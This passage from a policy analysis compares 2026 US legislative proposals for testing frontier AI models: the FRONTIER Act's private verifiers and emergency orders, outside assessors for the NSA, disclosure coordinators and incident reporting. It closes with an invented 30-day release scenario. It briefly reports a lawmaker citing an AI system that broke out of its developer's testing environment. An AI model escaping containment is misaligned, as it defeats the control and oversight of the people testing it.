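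Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more ambitious plan in their draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June. The bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The Department of Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation would also have run a shared testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, under CAISI's oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

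That draft would have made CAISI both a voluntary testing partner and the overseer of a compulsory system, which might have made developers less candid with it. It also drew opposition over a provision unrelated to testing, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

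### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills and moved most of the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors".

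The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, so CAISI would no longer have to be both tester and regulator. The duties depend on a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026):

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
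- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outsider audit its compliance every year.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses.

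The verifier would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

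The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the most complete answer so far to who would act on a bad evaluation result. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one. By comparison, legislators from both parties questioned the legal basis of the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, and Commerce withdrew them at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could presumably still use export controls for other purposes.

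The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places only a limited technical check on the Secretary. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can decide against the advice. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the question, so a Secretary who had published none could restrict a model, or decline to, without an assessment. The consultation clause also doesn't mention the NSA, the health department or the weapons laboratories.

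Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so a strict verifier could lose customers. The bill offers some protection against this, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models fail, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate fix. That exception might encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make a serious warning harder to notice.

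Two other plans are both called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner's version, from July, would have NIST lead model testing and verification, according to Crowell & Moring. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of theirs on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a plan that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, and that would let states adopt stronger protections. It does not name the agency that would use those powers.

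### Who checks the NSA?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA is the domain lead for cyber. Mingyan Liu objects that its Director both sets and applies the standard. In practice, this could leave gaps in the test unnoticed. For example, if the classified test had ten hacking tasks and none involved a water plant's control systems, a model that is excellent at attacking water plants could score low and escape the label "covered frontier model". The people best placed to notice the omission would be the same people who chose the tasks.

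Liu's claim that nobody else has the expertise to catch errors is probably too strong, because CISA helps build the test, though it can only advise on the results.

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu recommends that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. Liu argues that the centres have no stake in whether a model gets the label, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding. She accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and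 technical staff.

The centres are independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA and would choose the assessors. The check would be stronger if CISA or the Energy Department chose one of the assessors.

Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a powerful model early. Without published criteria, a hospital group that officials turned down could not tell whether the reason was its own weak security or a competitor's better connections.

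The American AI Security Act would separate the two jobs differently, with Commerce writing the rules and the NSA reviewing models. That would let the NSA use its knowledge of attacks without setting the standard it applies. But a good cyber standard depends on secrets that the NSA holds, so Commerce's staff might simply copy whatever the NSA suggested. The division would work only if Commerce employed people who could argue with the NSA on technical points.

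Domain leads could also end up with competing emergency powers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophes, while the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce the exclusive power to restrict models when such a catastrophe is imminent. If Congress passed both, a legal dispute over which Secretary was in charge could take up the first hours of an emergency.

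### More than one tester

On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the White House to give CAISI, the Energy Department and its laboratories the capacity to test advanced models independently, alongside qualified private testers (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They argued that testing has to keep pace with rapid progress in AI. Of the proposals, theirs comes closest to having several agencies check the same danger. The plan would work as a check only if the laboratories wrote their own tests instead of using CAISI's.

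Garcia and Siegel Singh would give the government a less direct role. Their clearing house would accredit private auditors, collect an opt-in fee from industry and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors therefore could not win business by being lenient, which is the main temptation in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could combine the two plans by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers. As Garcia and Siegel Singh designed it, though, the clearing house depends on developers agreeing to pay, and developers would have less reason to join the more they had to hide.

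Private auditors would also struggle with weapons secrets. They could check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but for nuclear questions they would need the kind of help the NNSA gave Anthropic.

### Getting a warning to the people who can use it

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what happens after the tests than on who runs them. It proposes a system modelled on the private reporting of software flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, would report a worrying capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to working groups of "defender" agencies, each with an appointed lead, which would analyse the threat and respond.

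For example, a developer might find before release that its model is unusually good at attacking industrial equipment. The coordinator would alert the agencies that protect that equipment, and they could use the model to look for weaknesses while few others had access to it. The researchers also considered an openly available biological design tool that gradually improves at designing pathogens. Nobody can hold back the release of such a tool, so the reports would help agencies follow its progress and prepare countermeasures.

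O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They also asked Congress to give CAISI more money so that other agencies could take part in evaluations or audit those the companies run themselves. Their working groups address what they call a "defense gap", meaning that no one is clearly responsible for some risks, especially new ones such as deception by AI systems.

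Their plan depends on good tests, which they assumed others would develop. It also depends on agreement about what to report, and many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies worried about liability might flood the coordinator with trivial findings, or leave out serious ones that seemed to fall outside the rules. The coordinator also could not make a working group act.

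Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous capabilities, thefts or loss of control within seven days. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate.

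The table leaves out plans that do not yet say who would test.

| Proposal | Design | Who tests | Who decides | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's 2024 framework | Left open | The oversight body | The oversight body | Yes, through licences |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | One agency | Energy Department | Nobody sets a pass mark at first | They must take part |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Lead agency | CAISI | Nobody | No |
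| FRONTIER Act | Lead agency with private verifiers | Developers and verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Yes |
| Liu's assessors | Domain lead with an outside check | Research centres | Cleared agencies | No |
| Cantwell and Rounds | Several testers | CAISI, Energy laboratories and private testers | Left open | Left open |
| Auditing clearing house | Coordinator for private auditors | Accredited auditors | No release decision | Only if they opt in |
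| O'Brien and colleagues | Coordinator with working groups | Developers, researchers and agencies | Each defender agency, for its own response | They must report |

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the 3 November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to agree, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

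Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September to combine the pieces of his package for a floor vote in December, but none had reached the House floor by then. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

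Responsibility for AI is also divided within Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it. The bill on CAISI went to the Science Committee, while Energy and Commerce is mainly responsible for the FRONTIER Act. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, Congress could pass a law that puts the Commerce Department in charge of testing while several committees argue over which of them oversees it.

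### Thirty days with one model

An invented case shows how three of the designs would work under pressure. A developer gives the government a model 30 days before release. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and it also gives useful help to beginners in a virology laboratory. We'll make the same assumptions about the work throughout:

- Cyber testing takes 7 days.
- Biology testing starts with 4 days of automated questions. The answers are worrying, so virologists then spend 10 days examining the model, if enough of them are available.
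- The two teams need 6 days for a combined test, which can start once the cyber testing ends.
- If officials ask for a new safeguard, the developer needs 5 days to build it and the testers need 2 days to check it.

The cyber testers will say "release", because network defenders want the model and foreign competitors are close behind. The biology testers will say "wait".

Under a single lead, the agency receives the model on day 1 and both teams start on day 2. The cyber team finishes on day 8. The automated biology questions take until day 5, but the agency employs few virologists, so their part takes 15 days and ends on day 20.

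Both teams report to the same director. On day 8 she notices that neither has asked whether the model could combine its two skills, and she orders a combined test. The test runs from day 9 to day 14 and shows that the model can break into the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders and make an order for a dangerous sequence look harmless.

On day 21 the director has to choose between "release" and "wait". She lets the cyber functions go ahead, but asks the developer to limit detailed virology help to verified laboratories and to block attacks on DNA suppliers. The developer finishes on day 26 and the testers on day 28, which leaves her two days. She is clearly answerable for the result, but if her small biology team has misjudged the danger, nobody else in government is likely to find out.

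**Domain leads.** The cyber agency has an agreement with the developer, so it receives the model on day 1, finishes on day 8 and says "release". The biology agency has to negotiate its own terms and prepare secure computers, so it doesn't receive the model until day 6. Although it has plenty of virologists, they finish on day 20, the same day as the single agency's overworked team, and say "wait".

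Neither agency tests the two skills together. The cyber agency sees a DNA supplier as a small company with ordinary software, far down the list of critical targets, and the biology agency treats breaking into the supplier's computers as a cyber matter.

On day 21 there is still time to build and check a safeguard, but nobody has the authority to ask for one on behalf of the whole government. Each agency stands by its advice. White House staff hold a meeting on day 26 that ends with a request for more information. On day 30 the developer releases the model and truthfully says that a government agency had no objection. If someone later misuses the model, the cyber agency can say that it was never asked about viruses, and the biology agency can say that it advised waiting.

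Under **a lead with contributors**, the lead agency receives the model on day 1 and shares it that day, under agreements the agencies signed months earlier. The cyber tests end on day 8. The health department supplies enough virologists to finish on day 15, and the lead assigns the combined test to one named person from each team. The combined test ends on day 14 with the same discovery about DNA suppliers.

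On day 16 the agencies meet and disagree. On day 17 the lead agency's director decides to ask for the two safeguards and records her reasons. An agency has one day to appeal, and its head must sign the appeal. A panel of deputy secretaries then has three days to answer. These deadlines are far shorter than those for disputes over export licences.

If nobody appeals, the testers finish checking the safeguards on day 24. If the cyber agency appeals on day 18 and the panel upholds the director's decision on day 21, the testers finish on day 28, four days later than without an appeal. The developer could avoid this delay by starting work on the safeguards while the panel deliberates.

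| | Single lead | Domain leads | Lead with contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testers have the model | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 1 |
| Cyber testers say "release" | Day 8 | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Combined test ends | Day 14 | Never starts | Day 14 |
| Biology testers say "wait" | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 15 |
| Someone decides | Day 21 | Nobody does | Day 17, or day 21 after an appeal |
| Safeguards ready and checked | Day 28 | Never requested | Day 24, or day 28 after an appeal |
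| Who answers for the decision | The director | Nobody | The director, or the panel if it overrules her |

We chose these numbers, and different ones would change the ranking. A single agency with plenty of virologists would finish as early as the lead agency with contributors and would need no appeals. Domain leads would do much better with one access agreement and an official above them who could decide on day 21.

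A lead agency with contributors also depends on other agencies keeping their promises. If the health department sends its virologists five days late, the director decides on day 22 and the testers finish on day 29. If there is an appeal as well, they finish on day 33, after the release.

Private verifiers would not necessarily be faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that decides its earlier approval no longer holds has up to seven days to report that decision. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the Under Secretary a response, along with the verifier's opinion of that response. If the verifier made its decision on day 8 and both took the full time allowed, the process would end on day 36. The 72-hour rule is much faster, but it applies only when the verifier considers the catastrophic risk imminent.

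Under a voluntary system, the lead agency can only ask a developer to delay a release. Most developers would probably agree to a few more days to avoid a public quarrel, but one that feared losing customers to a competitor might not. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the release if the risk was "present or impending". A cautious Secretary might not be convinced that it was if biology testers had found that beginners could follow the model's advice but had no sign that anyone was planning an attack.
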